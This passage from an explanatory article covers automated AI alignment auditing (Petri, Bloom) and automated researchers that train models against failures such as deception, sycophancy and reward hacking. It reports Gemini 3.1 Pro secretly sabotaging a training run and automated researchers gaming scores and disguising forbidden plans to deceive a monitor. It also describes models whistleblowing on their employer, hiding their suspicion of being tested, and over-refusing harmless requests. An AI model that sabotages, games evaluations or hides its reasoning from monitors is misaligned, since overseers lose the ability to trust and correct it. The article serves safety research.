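The researchers ran this scenario 20 times on each of 12 models and used GPT-5.5 to classify the outcomes. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 runs and kept it secret in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly once. The other ten models never interfered secretly, although several often blocked or changed the run openly, as Claude Opus 4.6 did 13 times.

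This is good evidence that Gemini 3.1 Pro can behave this way, but weak evidence about how the models rank. Lynch and colleagues had refined the scenario mainly on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and a version tailored to another model might have led it to do the same. The sample is also small. A model that secretly sabotaged one run in ten would still show no sabotage in twenty runs 12% of the time.

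### From finding to measuring

Petri suits open-ended exploration. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) presents a companion tool for measuring how common a known behaviour is. The researcher describes the behaviour, one model works out what would count as an example, and another writes many scenarios that might elicit it. A third model plays the user and the tools, and a judge scores the transcripts. Bloom then reports the share of transcripts that scored at least 7 out of 10.

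The team checked Bloom on ten versions of Claude that it had instructed to behave oddly, for example by defending the moral worth of inanimate objects. Bloom clearly separated nine of them from the ordinary model. The tenth was supposed to promote itself, but the ordinary model promoted itself about as much. In a second check, people scored 40 transcripts, and the scores of the best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, had a rank correlation of 0.86 with theirs. That figure slightly overstates how good the judge is, because the team had refined the judge's instructions by studying the mistakes of Claude models.

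The models that run an audit have their own quirks. In Petri's first trial, which covered 14 target models and 111 situations, five models each served as both auditor and judge. GPT-5 gave OpenAI's models more lenient scores than the other judges did. As an auditor, Gemini 2.5 Pro confused its role with the target's about 10% of the time. Simulated users used the word "curious" 233 times as often as real ones, which could reveal to the target that it was being tested.

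Despite these flaws, Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. In May 2026 it handed the tool's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that results would not depend on an AI company.

### Letting models look for the cure

Once a failure can be scored, a company can train a model to improve its score. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner also automated the search for the training method. They chose ten failures and, for each, a small open model with plenty of room to improve. Two of the failures, jailbreaks and prompt injection, involve an attacker. The other eight include deception, sycophancy (flattery) and cheating.

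For each failure, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. A copy would read a survey of published methods, write a proposal, train the small model for about half an hour and receive a score. It could read the other copies' results, but not the test questions. It was also not allowed to train the model on answers from Claude or any larger model, since that would mostly show that a small model can imitate a better-behaved one. A monitor, also Opus 4.8, read the code and blocked proposals that broke the rules.

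The researchers measured progress as the share of the "gap" that a method closed. For one test, with scores from 0 to 1, this is

$$\text{gap closed}=\frac{\text{score after training}-\text{score before}}{1-\text{score before}}$$

The gap is the difference between a model's score before training and a perfect score on the test. Training that raises a model's rate of honest answers from 40% to 70% closes half the gap, as does training that raises it from 90% to 95%, though the second model had far fewer failures to remove. Closing the whole gap would not make a model perfectly safe, because the gap only covers what the test measures.

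Each failure had three to five tests, and the overall score was the geometric mean of their results. If a method closed 90%, 90% and 10% of the gap on three tests, its score would be 43%, whereas an ordinary average would be 63%. A method that made no improvement on one of the tests scored zero overall. This pushed the automated researchers towards methods that worked across all the tests.

The table gives the score of the best method for each failure, and describes a further test that the automated researchers never saw.

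| Failure | Gap closed | Unseen test |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 96% | Text adventures that set points against ethics |
| Deception | 82% | New incentives to deceive |
| Prompt injection | 79% | An agent that uses tools |
| Jailbreaks | 67% | An unfamiliar kind of jailbreak |
| Social bias | 60% | New occupations, in scenes with two people |
| Privacy violation | 57% | A different set of privacy rules |
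| Power seeking | 41% | New text adventures |
| Hallucination | 40% | Checking summaries against their sources |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | Science questions |
| Sycophancy | 26% | False premises and repeated pushback |

The figures come from Chen and colleagues. The two best results are for failures that no attacker provokes, so the absence of an attacker did not prevent progress. The two failures that involve an attacker are also near the top. The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the models and tests differ.

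The leading method beat the untrained model on all ten unseen tests. The chosen methods also improved models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. Petri's audits, which were not used to choose these methods, found less of the bad behaviour for almost every failure.

Using several tests seems to have been essential. When one team of automated researchers worked on a single prompt injection test, its best method closed 71% of the gap. The same method closed 2% of the gap on a second prompt injection test and made the model worse on a third (−12%). Optimising a score can therefore overfit, just as training on one attacker's favourite trick can.

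Some of the improvement at the top of the rankings may also be overfitting. For deception, a mid-ranked method scored about as well on Petri as the winner did.

Chen and colleagues report in their appendix that the treatment also lowered scores on a test of following precise instructions. Scores fell for all ten failures, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Anthropic's summary, however, says that Claude found fixes that did not degrade the models' capabilities. The researchers' check rejected a method only if the drop exceeded roughly 11 to 13 points, so it could not catch a moderate loss.

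### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 people to propose methods for seven of the ten failures. All had worked on AI safety for at least a year and had published on one of the failures. They had up to eight hours per idea and submitted 30 ideas, which the team implemented. For all seven failures, the best automated method beat the best human idea, which took the search 6.4 hours on average.

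People had to get their methods right the first time, while Claude could try about 150 methods per failure and learn from each score, so the researchers don't treat this as a direct comparison. A method also scored zero if it damaged the model's abilities, and for three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero. A person who saw such a result could often have adjusted the method and tried again.

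Claude's advantage also depends on whether it is compared with the average human idea or the best one. On deception, Claude's best methods closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs, while six human ideas averaged 20%. But Anthropic says Claude's best method did only 20% better than the best human idea, so at least one person's idea must have been far better than the average.

I think a second experiment is more informative. In it, 30 new automated runs each started from one of the human ideas, and they did about as well as runs that chose their own direction. For well-studied failures, the main limit seems to be the number of attempts, and attempts are cheap. An automated researcher costs about $4 an hour to run, compared with the $150 the human researchers earned.

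The automated researchers sometimes cheated. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods, and in 26 of those cases Claude had resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance. In other cases, it imitated a test's format in its training data or disguised a forbidden plan to deceive the reviewer. None of the methods the study reported as best were flagged. The monitor relied partly on Claude's written reasoning, and a future model might reason less openly.

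### The trial on Claude Opus 4.8

The small models had at most 7 billion parameters. To try the approach on a model closer to a product, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of Opus 4.8, which had received some initial training on good behaviour but not most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. Sonnet 5 had to reduce all ten failures at once. It could write training data but not change the training method, and its score came from Petri's audits.

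In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions. The best used about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap between the early version's audit score and a perfect score. The released version of Opus 4.8 had closed 72%, so Sonnet 5's solution achieved about nine tenths of the improvement from Anthropic's full procedure on this measure.

Anthropic calls the solution roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its usual procedure. That comparison is generous, because the usual procedure has to prepare a model for far more than ten failures. Sonnet 5 also chose its winner with the same kind of audit that produced the 65%, which gives the winner an advantage over a model that Anthropic trained for many other purposes. Nobody tested whether the improvement would last through further reinforcement learning, during which models often learn to cheat.

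One aim of the trial was to show that a weaker model can improve the behaviour of a stronger one. Sonnet 5 is only slightly weaker than Opus 4.8 (they score 156 and 158 on a general capability index), so the result provides little evidence about models with a much larger gap in capability.

Two longer runs on open models gave less impressive results. Twelve copies of Opus 4.8 worked for a week on each model, again on ten kinds of failure at once. They reached 22% on a model with 32 billion parameters and 39% on one with 72 billion. Another solution reached 48% on the smaller model, but the researchers rejected it because it made the model refuse too many harmless requests. Over-refusal contributed to 69 of the 73 rejections in that run.

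### Failures that nobody has measured

An automated researcher can only improve an existing score, and some failures have no test to score them. They may be too new or too rare, or they may have seemed too minor in weaker models to justify a test. Some attackers publish what they find, which draws attention to gaps in a company's testing, but users whom a model flatters may never notice that anything went wrong.

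One reply is that new measures have become much quicker to develop. Gupta and colleagues produced tests for four behaviours and ran them on 16 models in only a few days. Petri can also reveal behaviour its user wasn't looking for, because the judge scores every transcript on all its scales.

This helps once someone suspects the right problem. When Anthropic released Petri in 2025, it found that models were good at producing variations on a scenario but poor at inventing realistic ones from scratch. Models have improved greatly since then, but Chen and colleagues still assign people to choose or build the tests.

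Slow feedback is another obstacle. Hundreds of attempts are possible when each one takes half an hour of training and a quick test. But if a failure appears only after an agent has worked for several days, each attempt takes days to evaluate. Chen and colleagues worry that progress on such failures will lag behind progress in capabilities.

### When the model suspects a test

If a model behaves well only because it thinks it is being tested, both the audit and any training based on the audit will overstate its safety. Newer models have tended to voice this suspicion more often. Gupta and colleagues saw it frequently in the newest Claude models of late 2025, and Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) found it more often in Gemini 3 Pro than in Gemini 2.5 Pro.

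Developers have responded by making the tests more realistic. Petri 2.0 added a second model that checks each of the auditor's messages and sends implausible ones back to be rewritten. Together with better scenario descriptions, this reduced how often Claude models voiced suspicion that they were being tested by a median of 47%. But some models then showed less unrequested initiative, apparently because they missed opportunities to misbehave that had become too subtle. A lower score in a realistic test therefore does not necessarily mean that a model is better behaved.

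In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave the auditor system messages, tools and code from real use. They then showed a model an audit and a real conversation and asked it to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the audit 32.8% of the time, up from 4.6%, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. The rate of cheating in the audits didn't change significantly. This is the best reply to the objection, since cheating should have risen if the artificial setting had been suppressing it. The reply is only partial, because the model could still usually spot the improved audits.

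Suspecting a test might also make a model look worse than it is. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model that sabotaged the training run, wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that the scenario might be a test. It sabotaged secretly in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight, but there are too few runs to show a difference. Still, it may have been playing a role in what it took to be a story. In Petri's first trial, models sometimes reported their employer to outsiders for dumping clean water into the ocean, even though the documents said the water was harmless. Anthropic suggests that the models were responding to narrative patterns more than to any harm.

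In the Opus 4.8 trial, Chen and colleagues rejected any training method that made the model more suspicious of tests, but their judge could detect only suspicion that showed in the conversation. A method that taught the model not to show its suspicion would have passed. Similarly, penalising a model for writing about its shortcuts can teach it to take them without mentioning them.
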